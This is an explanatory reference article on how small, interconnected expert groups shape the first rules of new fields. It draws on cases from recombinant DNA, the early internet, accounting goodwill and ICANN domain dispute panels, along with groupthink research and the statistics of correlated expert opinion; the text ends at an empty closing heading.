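# Thin expertise pools in young regulatory fields and the errors they produce

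## What a thin expertise pool is and how new fields get their first rules

Governments, funders and professional bodies often have to write rules for a technology that only a few people understand. Most of those people build the technology, invest in it or study it with grant funding, and they usually end up advising on the rules or drafting them. A field has a *thin expertise pool* when few people can advise on its rules, or when many can but they have close ties through employers, funders, training or friendship. A *young regulatory field* is one whose first binding or widely followed rules are recent or still in draft. Scholars disagree about how much harm thin pools do in young fields, and what kind.

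A shortage of experts is easier to spot than a large pool of experts who rely on the same few sources of money, training and information. Suppose two hundred people can competently judge a proposed rule for a new kind of reactor, but three firms employ most of them, and nearly all learned the subject in the same few departments from the same data. A regulator who consults forty of them may hear nearly the same opinion from each.

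In *Public health and expert failure* (2021), the economist Roger Koppl defines an expert as anyone paid for an opinion and tries to identify when expert advice is likely to be bad. He argues that the risk rises when one group of experts has a monopoly, when the advice comes from only one or a few disciplines, or when the experts have only one buyer. In the United States, police and prosecutors are often the only significant customers for forensic science, so even competing laboratories depend on the same client and have reason to avoid opinions the client would dislike.

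This can matter even when nobody lies. In Koppl's example, an econometrician searches harder for mistakes after an unwelcome result than after a welcome one. Each check is honest, but the published results are skewed toward welcome ones.

### From an informal group to a law

In a new field, an informal group of practitioners often drafts the first guidance, a funder or agency adopts it, and legislators later copy much of it into law. The best-known example is recombinant DNA, the technique of joining DNA from different organisms. In the spring of 1974, the Stanford biologist Paul Berg and a few colleagues met at MIT, then published a letter asking other scientists to pause certain experiments. Aidinoff and Kaiser's *We've Been Here Before* traces what followed. The US National Academy of Sciences asked Berg's group to convene a meeting, held in February 1975 at Asilomar in California. In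 June 1976, the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare issued guidelines that drew heavily on the Asilomar recommendations and covered researchers funded by the National Institutes of Health. Cambridge, Massachusetts, turned safety rules into a local ordinance in February 1977, after months of public meetings. The city added a biohazards committee and regular laboratory inspections, which the federal guidelines did not require.

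Accounts differ on how narrow the Asilomar group was. Aidinoff and Kaiser describe it as almost entirely life scientists. Vermeer's *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (2024) quotes Berg's later recollection that the 140 or so participants included lawyers, journalists and government officials. Both can be right, since a group that size can include some non-scientists and still consist mostly of life scientists.

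Most of the early internet's rules were drafted and adopted without becoming law. From the late 1960s, engineers worked out the technical rules in open, informal memos called Requests for Comment, while the US Department of Defense and later the National Science Foundation paid for much of the network. Private operators took over the foundation's backbone network in 1995. By then the Internet Engineering Task Force, a private standards body, had become one of the main places where engineers settled the protocols. Vermeer notes that the task force once refused a US government request to change the protocols to give officials lawful access to communications.

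In cryptocurrency, by contrast, US authorities spent years bringing enforcement actions instead of writing rules, according to the law firm Cahill's *Slowly, Then All at Once* (2026). Axios' *House passes sweeping crypto market structure bill* (2025) reports that the House voted 294 to 134 on 17 July 2025 for what would be the industry's first comprehensive federal rules. The Senate Banking Committee advanced the bill by 15 votes to 9 on 14 May 2026 and the next day posted *What They Are Saying* (2026), a page of praise from industry leaders. Such praise is weak evidence that the industry shaped the bill, but it is understandable that people ask whether it did. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Senate Republicans Release Updated Crypto Market Structure Text* (2026) reports that Senate Republicans published a version merging the work of two committees on 22 July.

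AI safety governance is the youngest of the four fields. AI companies wrote its first guidance themselves when leading developers began to publish frontier safety frameworks in 2023. These policies tie stronger safeguards to dangerous capabilities in a company's models. Also in 2023, a US executive order gave many federal bodies tasks on AI safety and risk management, but President Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025.

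First rules deserve more attention than later amendments because the people who write them have the most influence over a technology while they know the least about its effects. David Collingridge described this problem in 1980, and it is now called the Collingridge dilemma. A new technology's design is easy to change, but by the time people can see its effects, changing it has become hard. Vermeer gives the example of the internet's domain name system, which might have made censorship harder for authoritarian governments if it had been designed differently at the start.

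### Four kinds of error

Drafters can leave out a risk or the interests of a group that the rule will affect. Koppl points to the United Kingdom's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which had no economists in its core group during the covid-19 pandemic. Koppl blames that gap, at least in part, for the government's failure to weigh the economic costs of lockdowns. The link is plausible, but the evidence is circumstantial. The complaint Koppl cites came from a House of Commons committee and was about analysis by the Treasury, which has plenty of economists.

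Drafters can also recognize a risk but overestimate or underestimate it. In 1976 the US government acted against a swine flu epidemic that never came. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, by Hansen and Tickner, counts the response as a genuine case of needless regulation that led to some deaths.

A rule may favour the people who write it. Companies are most often suspected of this, but agencies have interests too. In the 1970s the US National Security Agency tried to use arms-export rules to limit the spread of public key cryptography, a method that lets people exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key. Vermeer recounts that officials there feared losing some of their ability to collect foreign intelligence. Protecting that ability served the agency's own interests and also a real public purpose. The two often coincide, which makes this error hard to prove.

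Finally, a rule can outlast the reasons for it. US export controls on encryption led technical standards makers to include a deliberately weak "export-grade" option. The government dismantled most of the controls within a few years of 1996, but weak encryption survived in some standards. Vermeer links the practice to vulnerabilities revealed in 2023 in a radio standard used by public safety organisations.

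All four differ from the mistake that anyone would have made with the knowledge of the day. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), a collection of fourteen case studies, has examples of both avoidable and unavoidable errors. Its closing chapter separates three states of knowledge: *risk*, where people know the possible harms and their probabilities; *uncertainty*, where they know the harms but not the probabilities; and *ignorance*, where they do not know the harms. The agency judges that the damage to the ozone layer from chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, belongs under ignorance until 1974. Asbestos involved both kinds of error. The first clear warning about its dust dates from 1898, but its link to the cancer mesothelioma counts as unknown before 1959. An official who ignored the dust in 1950 thus made an avoidable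 error about lung disease and an unavoidable one about mesothelioma. Such dates are open to dispute, and the agency concedes that some people see missed clues about CFCs before 1974.

Only avoidable errors count against a thin pool. If nobody anywhere knew of a harm, a larger committee would have missed it too.

### Three questions, and where they are weak

Three questions help sort early rules. Was the rule wrong? Did a qualified outsider say so at the time? Did the rule stay in force after people knew of the error? These questions were devised for this reference and are not an established test, though they have a forerunner. The European Environment Agency asked its case authors to date the early warnings, analyse how people used or ignored them, and describe the costs that followed. edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows* reports that the agency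 also told them to judge by the "spirit of the times" and not by hindsight.

If a rule was wrong and an outsider with relevant knowledge objected on the record, the drafters could have found a better answer, and the make-up of the pool may well have caused the error. If no outsider objected, ignorance is the more likely explanation, although it is also possible that everyone with the relevant knowledge was already in the pool. The question about persistence identifies a separate failure, since a rule that was reasonable when written can still do harm if nobody revises it.

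The test has a real weakness, because people looking back can almost always find someone who dissented. A contested rule may draw dozens of objections, and if people predict enough different problems, one of them will be right by luck. Qualified people also raise false alarms. In 1998 *The Lancet* published a study of twelve children that suggested a link between autism and the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine. The link was not real, and Hansen and Tickner list the episode among alarms that never led to regulation.

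Knowing how things turned out may also make the correct objection look more obvious than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff reported this effect, hindsight bias, in 1975. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat his experiment, with 890 participants, and two failed ones. Even if the bias is small, a dissenter may still have been right by luck. A dissenter should therefore count only if they named the particular fault before the outcome and gave reasons that held up. It also matters how many equally qualified people were saying the opposite.

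The choice of cases is a bigger problem. Many of the well-known histories were written because something went wrong, so nobody knows how often thin pools fail. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, showed how misleading this can be with a claim from development economics. Scholars had looked at five fast-growing countries (Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico), noticed that all five governments tightly controlled labour, and concluded that this helped growth. Among East Asian countries alone, labour repression seemed to go with growth, accounting for 56% of the variation. In a much wider sample of developing countries, where slow-growing countries repressed labour just as often, the figure fell to 7% and the slope was slightly negative.

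Finding that several bad rules came from thin expertise pools proves little without also examining good rules from thin pools and bad rules from broad ones. Nobody has assembled such a sample, and the existing collections are not adequate substitutes. All fourteen cases in the European Environment Agency's first volume were missed warnings. Its editors invited industry to submit examples of needless precaution but received none they thought suitable. The second volume, *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), set out to include such examples but still consists mostly of missed warnings.

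Hansen and Tickner gathered 88 alleged cases of needless regulation from the literature and accepted four as genuine: swine flu, saccharin, food irradiation and a maize blight. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks, and in another third the science was unsettled. The count is evidence against the claim that overreaction is widespread, but it isn't a failure rate, because they started from a list of complaints rather than from all regulations and accepted a case only where the evidence of safety was strong. They also studied health and environmental hazards in general, regardless of who had written the rules.

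Other collections of cases are slanted in other ways. Vermeer picked technologies whose governance influential people were already proposing as a model for AI. *Oversight of emerging science and technology* (Gunashekar, Parks and colleagues, 2019) drew on examples from experts around the world and an online search. Its ten cases, chosen together with Wellcome, the foundation that commissioned the work, include apparent successes such as mobile banking in Kenya. Recombinant DNA and the internet also owe much of their fame to admirers. Picking cases for their success distorts the picture too, in the opposite direction.

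### Three views of the problem

One view is that experts favor the people they depend on when writing rules. Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated industry's influence produces a policy against the public interest. Another view is that members of a small group, however honest, make the same mistakes because they share training, data and assumptions. Defenders of small groups can accept both dangers and still argue that a few competent people are the best a new field can have, because outsiders know less and waiting for a broader pool also has drawbacks.

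The views differ first on the direction the errors should take. If dependence is the cause, mistakes should tend to benefit whoever pays the experts. Shared assumptions should also push mistakes in one direction, but those mistakes may well hurt the experts themselves, as when scientists overrate a danger and hold up their own laboratories' work for years. Koppl's example of the econometrician is harder to classify, because there the incentive works through an honest blind spot.

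Critics of small groups expect that outsiders could have caught important errors, while defenders expect that most outside objections would have been wrong or too vague to use. Changing who pays the experts does not correct an assumption they all learned in graduate school, and adding disciplines helps little if one company funds them all. Defenders would rather let the small group write provisional rules and correct them as knowledge grows. This requires someone who can change the rules once the errors show, and if Collingridge was right, changing them will be difficult by then.

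## The view that experts write rules for those they depend on

Economists usually trace the modern theory of regulatory capture to George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). Stigler argued that industries generally seek out regulation and shape it for their own benefit, because governments can do things no company can do alone, such as keeping out new competitors or fixing prices. Politicians get votes and money in return. A few firms that each stand to gain millions will organise to win a favourable rule, while customers who each lose a few dollars a year have little reason to oppose it. Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. States tended to allow heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them and where railways faced less competition from them.

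Expertise plays little part in this bargain. In a young field, though, officials need the industry's help to write the rules, even before anyone has offered them anything. The accounting scholar Karthik Ramanna built a theory around that dependence.

### Advice that nobody opposes

Ramanna (2015), in *Thin Political Markets*, starts from the premise that some knowledge comes only from practice. Auditors learn through their work which rules companies can follow and which they can dodge, and an accounting professor who doesn't practise can't fully replace them. Ramanna estimates that between five and fifty people in the world are true experts on a typical accounting question. They usually also have the most money at stake in the answer, because the rule will govern the same business in which they learned the subject.

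The public is absent from accounting rule-making. A change in the rules costs each person little and makes dull news, so politicians and journalists gain nothing by watching the rule-makers on the public's behalf. When the experts give advice, often nobody else involved knows enough to argue back, and the rule ends up favouring the experts. The standard remedy for capture is to bring in experts with no stake in the outcome, but Ramanna argues that a thin political market has none. No single group of companies is responsible, since a different group gets involved in each question.

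His most detailed example is about mergers. A company that buys another usually pays more than the target's assets minus its debts, and accountants call the excess goodwill. If a coffee shop has assets of $75,000 and debts of $30,000, someone who buys it for $100,000 has acquired $55,000 of goodwill. American companies used to spread that cost over the years in which they expected the purchase to bring in revenue. Goodwill of $100 million might reduce reported profits by $10 million a year for ten years.

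On 31 May 2000 the Financial Accounting Standards Board, the private body that sets US accounting rules, discussed goodwill accounting with Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and three large audit firms. The banks, which earn fees from mergers, wanted to drop the yearly charge. They suggested that managers estimate the goodwill's value from time to time and record a loss only if that value had fallen below the figure in the accounts. The auditors agreed. At a second meeting in September, Cisco, which bought other companies often, and the bank Merrill Lynch lobbied for a similar approach. By February 2001 the board had largely accepted this approach, and it published the final standard in June.

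Outsiders can't easily check a manager's estimate of future profits, so Ramanna and his colleague Ross Watts looked at companies where stock market signs made a loss of goodwill very likely. Only 31% recorded one, and companies were less likely to do so when the loss might reduce the chief executive's bonus. The link with bonuses is stronger evidence of self-interest, since some of the other 69% may have believed the market was wrong. Together the findings are good evidence that the rule lets managers serve their own interests, but they don't establish that lobbying produced the rule.

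The auditors' role is harder to excuse. Ernst & Young did not oppose the use of such estimates when it wrote to the board in 2001. Shareholders later sued the firm for failing to flag a client's overvalued goodwill, and the firm's lawyers replied that such estimates were "inherently judgmental and predictive".

### Influence without bad faith

None of this requires a bribe or the promise of a job. In an interview with ProMarket, the blog of a University of Chicago research centre, Ramanna contrasted his account with Stigler's idea of an exchange of favours and likened it to what the law professor James Kwak calls cultural capture.

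Kwak set out that idea in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2013), where he pointed to group identity, status and social ties to explain why US financial regulators had come to see the world much as bankers did. Regulators who think of themselves as financial professionals are more open to an argument from another financial professional than to the same argument from a consumer group. They may defer to people who seem cleverer or more successful than they are. They also find it harder to rule against people they meet at conferences, or whose children go to the same school, than against strangers. All three can affect an official who wants to serve the public and would refuse any favour.

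Cultural capture is difficult to detect because an official who adopts the industry's view may have absorbed it from friends or simply found the argument convincing, and both leave the same record of meetings and memos. The problem is worse in small fields, because nearly everyone who understands the subject trained or worked with everyone else.

Wendy Wagner, also a law professor, described a different route in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010). US agencies must consider the comments they receive on a proposed rule, and a court may strike the rule down if they overlook an important one. Companies can usually raise in court only the objections they have already put to the agency. This gives them a sound legal reason to submit everything they can think of, in as much technical detail as possible, and the law doesn't require them to keep it short. Environmental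 and consumer groups with small staffs can't keep up and start to drop out, leaving the agency to work through thousands of pages with the companies that remain. Some companies may overwhelm officials on purpose, but the mechanism Wagner describes doesn't depend on that intent.

When influence works through channels this subtle, almost any rule an industry likes can look captured. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), complained that scholars too often alleged capture on thin evidence. They want critics to state what the public interest required, specifically enough for others to dispute, and then to show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry. They also want critics to show that the industry intended the shift and that its efforts plausibly caused a good part of it.

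Ramanna's account of goodwill meets most of these requirements. It has a clear benchmark (profit should equal revenue minus the cost of earning it), a documented change and records of who attended the meetings. It is weakest on cause, because in the same reform the board abolished another method that had let some merging companies record no goodwill at all, so it may have made a trade that it thought worthwhile. Intent is harder to show in Kwak's version, because people can pass on their assumptions without trying to.

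### Domain name disputes as a test

Few young fields have records good enough to meet this standard. Domain name disputes come closer than most, because the decisions are public and anyone can count who made them. In October 1999 the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), the private non-profit that oversees the internet's naming system, issued a policy for settling disputes over names. Trademark owners wanted a cheap way to stop cybersquatters, who register other people's brands to resell them or to divert their customers. A trademark owner who files a complaint must prove that the name is identical or confusingly similar to the trademark, that the registrant has no legitimate interest in it, and that the registrant registered it and is using it in bad faith. If the panel deciding the case agrees, the company that sold the registration must cancel the name or transfer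 it to the trademark owner.

The complainant chooses which of several ICANN-approved providers will hear the case. Usually the provider then picks a single panelist from its own list to decide it. Either side can ask for three panelists instead, and then both sides help choose them. A provider depends on complainants to choose it, much as Koppl's forensic laboratories depend on the police.

Panelists apply a policy that other people drafted, but their decisions soon began to work like rules. In *Success by Default*, Mueller (2002) found that more than half of the decisions cited earlier ones. Complainants had won all twenty of the most-cited cases, and the registrant had offered no defence in sixteen of them. Nearly a fifth of all findings of bad faith rested on grounds the policy does not mention. The policy permits this because the grounds it lists are only examples, but it meant that panelists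 were deciding what counted as bad faith, often after hearing only one side.

In *Fair.com?*, Geist (2001), a law professor at the University of Ottawa, reviewed all 3,094 decisions issued up to 7 July 2001 to measure whether ICANN's domain name dispute system was fair. McCullagh (2001) summarized the results in *ICANN domain name dispute process appears biased, by M.Geist*. Complainants won just over 83% of cases decided by one panelist and 60% of those decided by three. At the National Arbitration Forum (NAF), an American provider, six people decided 512 of the 966 single-panelist cases, and complainants won 94% of those 512.

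NAF had 135 panelists. If it had assigned cases at random, any given six would have handled about 43 cases between them on average, and the six busiest might have handled roughly 80. The six busiest actually handled 512, which chance can't explain.

Geist suspected that providers steered cases to panelists who favoured trademark owners, because a high success rate for complainants attracts business. According to his figures, reported by IT World Canada, complainants won over 82% of the time at NAF and at the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, which together had 92% of the market. Complainants won 63% of the time at eResolution, a Canadian provider with 7% of the market.

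### Could undefended cases explain the gap?

NAF and other critics replied that Geist had mixed contested cases with uncontested ones. Many registrants never answer the complaint, and they nearly always lose. Their cases mostly go to single panelists, since a registrant who doesn't reply won't ask for a larger panel either.

The objection is serious, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose panel size makes no difference, and complainants win 94% of undefended cases and 65% of defended ones. Complainants will then win about 82% of single-panelist cases if 60% of those are undefended, and 65% of three-member cases if all of those are defended. The gap is 17 points, although no panelist has treated anyone differently.

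Geist (2002), in *Domain Dispute Bias Goes From Bad to Worse*, answered with a new count of 4,332 decisions that separated defended cases from undefended ones. He reported that registrants offered no defence in 54% of cases, and that complainants won 94% of those. In defended cases, complainants won 68% of the time before one panelist and 46% before three. This 22-point gap is among cases where both sides took part, so undefended cases can't be the whole explanation.

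The critics were probably right that undefended cases went mainly to single panelists, even though a large gap remains without those cases. If complainants win nearly all undefended cases whichever kind of panel hears them, including these cases should narrow the gap unless single panelists hear more of them. Including them hardly changed the gap, so Geist went too far in concluding that undefended cases made no difference at all.

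Leaving these cases out may also hide some of the bias that Geist was looking for, because registrants who expect an unfriendly panelist have less reason to spend money on a defence. Mueller, at Syracuse University, studied 3,362 decisions and found that complainants won 96% of the 1,740 undefended cases. Many of the absent registrants were plainly cybersquatters. One man, Syed Hussain, faced 29 complaints and answered none. But Mueller estimated that about a quarter of undefended cases had no solid evidence of bad faith apart from the registrant's silence.

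One of Mueller's examples is openmail.com, which an Italian software company registered in 1997 and used to offer personal email accounts. Hewlett-Packard, which owned the trademark OpenMail, filed a complaint and won when the Italian company did not reply. A reseller of another Hewlett-Packard product, OpenView, had registered openview.com. It defended its right to the name and kept it. Mueller's estimate of a quarter is rough and rests on his reading of short, one-sided files. If it is close to right, then in about the first year and a half, several hundred people lost names that a stricter panelist might have let them keep.

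The policy does not treat silence as a confession. As CircleID's *UDRP panelists getting standard right where no response is filed* (2019) points out, complainants are supposed to prove their claims even when nobody contests them, but a long line of decisions has held otherwise. NAF's decisions regularly stated that a failure to reply "permits the inference that the complainant's allegations are true". Decisions at eResolution insisted on proof. The difference shows up in Geist's figures for the share of cases that complainants won:

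| Provider | Undefended cases | Defended cases |
|---|---|---|
| NAF | 98% | 69% |
| WIPO | 92% | 70% |
| eResolution | 79% | 50% |

These figures are hard to compare because complainants choose the provider and may take different cases to each. Mueller found that 86% of claims at WIPO relied on a registered trademark, against 63% at eResolution. Claims without one are weaker. In defended cases, panels rejected 29% of claims based on registered trademarks and 46% of those based on a pending application, the most common alternative. At those rates, the difference in claims would account for only about four of the twenty percentage points between WIPO and eResolution in defended cases. Other differences between the cases may matter too, but they would have to be large to explain the rest. eResolution closed in December 2001, which Geist blamed on its rivals' record of ruling for trademark owners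 more often.

The gap between one panelist and three is harder to interpret, because the parties choose the size of the panel. CircleID's *8 facts about 3 member panels in UDRP cases* (2016) reports that NAF, by then called the Forum, charged $1,300 for one panelist and $2,600 for three. A registrant who wanted three when the complainant had asked for one had to pay half the larger fee, or $1,300. Few people will spend that much to defend a hopeless claim to a name that costs a few dollars a year, so the registrants who do probably have better cases than the rest.

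More recent evidence fits this explanation. In *Repairing Trust in Domain Name Disputes Practices*, Adjibi, Avgetidis and colleagues (2026) trained software to extract details from 90,153 disputes decided between December 1999 and August 2024. In defended cases at four of the five current providers, complainants still won over 70% of the time before a single panelist, and less than half the time before three. They think parties ask for three panelists when the outcome looks uncertain. Complainants may also have another reason. Geist was surprised to find in 2001 that they requested three panelists more often than registrants did, and guessed that complainants with strong cases wanted to avoid an erratic panelist. Such requests would raise complainants' success rate before three panelists and make the effect of panel size look smaller than it is.

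Trademark owners' lawyers seem to pay attention to a provider's record. Adjibi and colleagues studied 291 law firms and other representatives that moved back and forth between providers, and found that 169 were more likely to choose a provider the better they had done there before. By their count, this kind of shopping may have affected up to 30% of all disputes. That upper bound is generous because it includes every dispute those representatives brought. A lawyer may also prefer a provider for its speed or location and happen to win there.

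### Who gets the cases

Geist's most damaging claim was about how NAF appointed panelists, and his criticism did little to change the practice. Ettedgui (2012), in *2012 Domain Name Dispute Study*, counted about 4,144 NAF decisions between March 2010 and July 2012. Seven of the 136 panelists on NAF's list took part in 1,921 of them, or 46%. Adding up his figures shows that complainants won 94% of the cases those seven heard and 87% of the others.

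Some or all of the seven-point difference may come from easier cases rather than from NAF preferring panelists who sided with trademark owners. Providers appoint the panel only after the registrant has replied or run out of time, so they already know which cases are undefended and can assign them to particular people. Muscovitch (2013), in *Who Decides "Default" NAF UDRP Cases?*, looked at the undefended cases that NAF had published so far that September and found that about a dozen panelists decided most of them. Many of the disputed domain names were obvious misspellings of famous brands, such as homeedepot.com and musiciansfreind.com, and almost any panelist would have ruled for the complainant in those cases.

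NAF told ICANN that the easy work went to so few people because some panelists were more available than others, and some turned down most cases or took too long to accept them. Muscovitch, a domain name lawyer, conceded that experienced panelists might be more reliable, but wondered why NAF then needed 134 names on its list. Panelists earn a fee for each case, so those who depend on the provider for a steady supply of quick cases have a reason to please it, whether or not anyone at NAF intended that.

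WIPO's record fits the theory much less well. Geist found in 2001 that WIPO had given none of its 1,629 single-panelist cases to two panelists regarded as sympathetic to registrants, but it otherwise spread its work more widely than NAF. The Register's *Professor tears ICANN domain dispute policy to pieces* reports that the six busiest panelists handled 17.2% of cases at WIPO and 53% at NAF. Domain Name Wire's *WIPO panelist selection numbers are very different from National Arbitration Forum. Why?* (2010) casts further doubt on Geist's suspicion, reporting that WIPO's five busiest panelists were all in the quarter of its panelists who ruled least often for complainants. WIPO said that it considered experience, language and nationality, among other things, when appointing panelists. The busiest panelists may also have received harder cases, including more before panels of three, so their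 lower rates don't prove that they were stricter with complainants.

Even so, complainants did about as well in defended cases at WIPO as at NAF. Trademark owners can evidently win most of the time even when a provider doesn't assign most of its cases to a few panelists. If bias explains some of those wins, much of it must come from something other than the choice of panelist.

By Carpenter and Moss's criteria, the evidence is mixed. The policy sets a benchmark by stating what complainants must prove. Panels drifted from that benchmark in undefended cases, which helped trademark owners. Complainants' power to choose the provider is a plausible cause, but no one has shown how many outcomes it changed, or that a provider ever appointed a panelist to please complainants.

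### What random assignment would show

According to PR Newswire's *New Report*, no rule requires providers to appoint single panelists at random. If a provider drew a name at random from its whole list for each case, every panelist would over time get a similar mix of blatant misspellings and difficult disputes. If some panelists still ruled for complainants much more often than others, the difference would come from the panelists, not their cases.

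The lottery would make it easy to judge how NAF used to assign cases. If its six busiest panelists of 2001 still ruled for complainants 94% of the time under the lottery, and everyone else did so 84% of the time, then giving the six just over half of all cases, as NAF did, would have raised complainants' overall success rate by about five percentage points. If the six instead ruled like their colleagues, their old record would have reflected only easier cases. A separate lottery for panel size would show whether three panelists decide differently from one, and another for the provider would keep lawyers' choice of provider from affecting the comparison.

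Choosing panelists by lottery would not reveal a leaning that they all share. Mueller, who was a WIPO panelist, wrote that the overwhelming majority of panelists were intellectual property lawyers at firms that served only trademark owners. He thought their training led them to treat every domain name as a trademark, although people also use domain names to criticise a company or describe a website's subject. In one case he cites, a panel ruled that adtsucks.com was confusingly similar to the security company ADT's trademark, partly because some internet users do not know English well.

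Direct conflicts of interest seem to be rare. Adjibi and colleagues checked the busiest panelists at each provider and found only nine disputes in which a panelist had ruled on a complaint from a company that the panelist's law firm later represented, on average about three years apart. This is reassuring about individual favours, but it is little evidence about the influence Kwak describes, which works through professional identity and needs no particular client. To detect that influence, someone would have to give the same files to lawyers from other fields, without telling them the original result, and see how often they reached a different one.

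## The view that a small group makes the same mistake together

Experts who gain nothing from a rule can still make the same mistake about it if they share training, data and assumptions. Consulting more people with the same background helps surprisingly little.

Psychologists have mostly studied how the members of a close group talk each other out of their doubts. Statisticians have studied a simpler problem that arises even among advisers who never meet. The psychological account is much better known, but the statistical one has stronger support.

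### Groupthink

The psychologist Irving Janis introduced the term *groupthink* in 1971 for a close group's habit of putting agreement ahead of testing its own judgement. He drew the idea from four American foreign policy disasters, which *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) lists as the failure to prepare for an attack on Pearl Harbor, the decision to cross into North Korea in 1950, the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba and the escalation of the Vietnam War. Janis compared them with two decisions he thought the US government had made well, on the Marshall Plan and the Cuban missile crisis. He later added the Watergate cover-up to the failures.

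Janis thought groupthink required a cohesive group, but that cohesion alone was not enough. Groupthink was more likely if the group cut itself off from outsiders, had a leader who pushed a favourite option, lacked a methodical way of reaching decisions, or drew its members from similar backgrounds. Stress raised the risk further, especially after a recent failure or when nobody could see a better plan than the leader's.

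*Groupthink* (Aldag, 2022) lists the eight symptoms that Janis expected groupthink to produce. Members feel invulnerable, explain away warnings, take their own morality for granted and hold crude stereotypes of their opponents. They put pressure on dissenters, keep their own doubts quiet and mistake the silence for agreement, while a few "mindguards" shield the rest from unwelcome information. The group then considers too few options and makes no plan for failure.

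A panel drafting the first rules for a technology could easily have members from similar backgrounds and little contact with outsiders. But Janis had in mind tense decisions under threat, such as the Bay of Pigs invasion, which are very different from writing a technical standard over eighteen months. As Aldag points out, Janis didn't claim that his theory applied to ordinary committee work.

The theory has also done poorly in tests. The most ambitious study of historical cases, by Philip Tetlock and colleagues in 1992, covered Janis's seven and three more. They used published histories to rate how each group had behaved, then compared the ratings with the pattern Janis described. Esser reports that the results matched Janis's classification of all seven original cases, and his suspicion that Neville Chamberlain's appeasement of Nazi Germany involved groupthink. The American missions to rescue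 the crew of the *Mayaguez*, a ship seized by Cambodian forces, and to free the hostages in Iran did not fit. The Iran mission failed badly, so a group can apparently avoid groupthink and still fail.

Tetlock's group also tested which of Janis's conditions led to the search for agreement. Faults in a group's structure and procedures were strongly linked to it, while cohesion and stress had almost no link. The ratings are open to hindsight bias, since the historians knew the outcomes, but laboratory results are similar. Esser reviewed eleven experiments and found little or no support for the claim that cohesion causes groupthink. In one, members of groups with no history together censored themselves more than members of established groups. The effect of leadership was more consistent. Groups whose leaders pushed a solution generally shared fewer facts and considered fewer alternatives, although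 one study had mixed results.

Turner and Pratkanis (1998), in *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, counted fewer than two dozen empirical studies in 25 years. Few of the experiments had produced the bad decisions that are supposed to be groupthink's hallmark, and none supported the whole chain from conditions to symptoms to failure. In *Threat, Cohesion, and Group Effectiveness*, Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues did produce poor decisions, as Janis would have predicted, by giving some groups a shared label and telling them that trainers would show a video of their discussion to classes if they did badly. According to Esser's summary, however, groups with neither the label nor the threat also did badly.

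The least favourable result comes from a role-playing experiment that Won-Woo Park published in 2000, which tested 23 of the theory's predictions. Aldag reports that two held up and seven came out significantly in the opposite direction. Aldag has criticised the theory since the 1990s and wants to abandon it. Esser thought it was too early to judge, partly because the measurements were so poor. On one commercial questionnaire, the items meant to measure a single symptom correlated only weakly with one another.

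Blaming a bad rule on groupthink therefore explains very little. The idea is still useful in a narrower form, because a chair who announces a preferred answer early is likely to hear less of what the members know. Friendship among the members, one of the ties that can make an expertise pool thin, seems to matter much less than Janis believed.

### Counting opinions that overlap

The statistical argument does not assume that advisers feel pressure to conform. Suppose *n* advisers each estimate how many injuries a technology will cause in a year, and their errors all have the same variance *v*, a measure of how widely the errors scatter. If the errors are independent, some advisers will guess too high and others too low, and averaging cancels much of the error. The variance of the average is *v*/*n*, so the average of twelve estimates has a twelfth of the variance of a single estimate.

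Now let the errors of any two advisers have correlation *r*. When *r* is 0, one adviser's error reveals nothing about another's, and when it is 1 they are always wrong together by the same amount. The variance of the average becomes *v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. The effective number of independent opinions is the number of fully independent advisers whose average would be equally precise. Setting the variance equal to *v* divided by that number gives:

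effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

*The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) derives this correction and notes that survey statisticians use the same one when they interview several people from one neighbourhood. However many advisers a regulator adds, the effective number never exceeds 1/*r*.

| Advisers | r = 0.1 | r = 0.39 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5.71 | 2.27 | 1.85 |
| 40 | 8.16 | 2.47 | 1.95 |
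| 100 | 9.17 | 2.52 | 1.98 |
| No limit | 10 | 2.56 | 2 |

With a correlation of 0.5 between members, a group of twelve advisers counts as about 1.8 independent opinions, and expanding it to a hundred adds less than a seventh of an opinion. Adding a second group of twelve with the same internal correlation, but independent of the first, doubles the total to about 3.7. Few outside groups are fully independent. If the correlation between members of different groups were 0.2, the 24 advisers would count as about 2.7 independent opinions, still more than the first group could provide at any size.

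Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out the limits for a more general model and called them "remarkably low". In practice, the limits depend on *r*, which researchers can measure only where the true answers eventually become known.

Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, used data from 40 panels in which 698 experts had estimated quantities from their own fields, such as the volume of a volcanic eruption, and given a range for each. Once the true values were known, Cooke could see where each fell within each expert's range. The average correlation between experts was 0.39. If that figure can stand in for *r*, a panel of seventeen, about the average size, was equivalent to between two and three independent experts.

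The substitution is rough, because Cooke correlated the experts' positions relative to the truth rather than the raw sizes of their errors. The experts were also less alike in how uncertain they were. Kallen and Cooke (2002) had earlier analysed 28 panels and found less dependence than they thought people might have supposed, though they added that a more sensitive measure might reveal more. In *An investigation of dependence in expert judgement studies with multiple experts*, Wilson (2017) examined all the studies in the same Delft University of Technology database and found that, where experts' errors were correlated, methods that allowed for this forecast better than methods that ignored it. The dependence is evidently large enough to matter, even if nobody can give a single value that holds across fields.

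Experts' shared mistakes seem to come more from their information than from their personalities. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* breaks the correlation between judges into five factors and finds that the most important is how closely related their evidence is. Two toxicologists may look at different animal studies and still make the same mistake if both studies used the same strain of rat.

### Votes and misleading evidence

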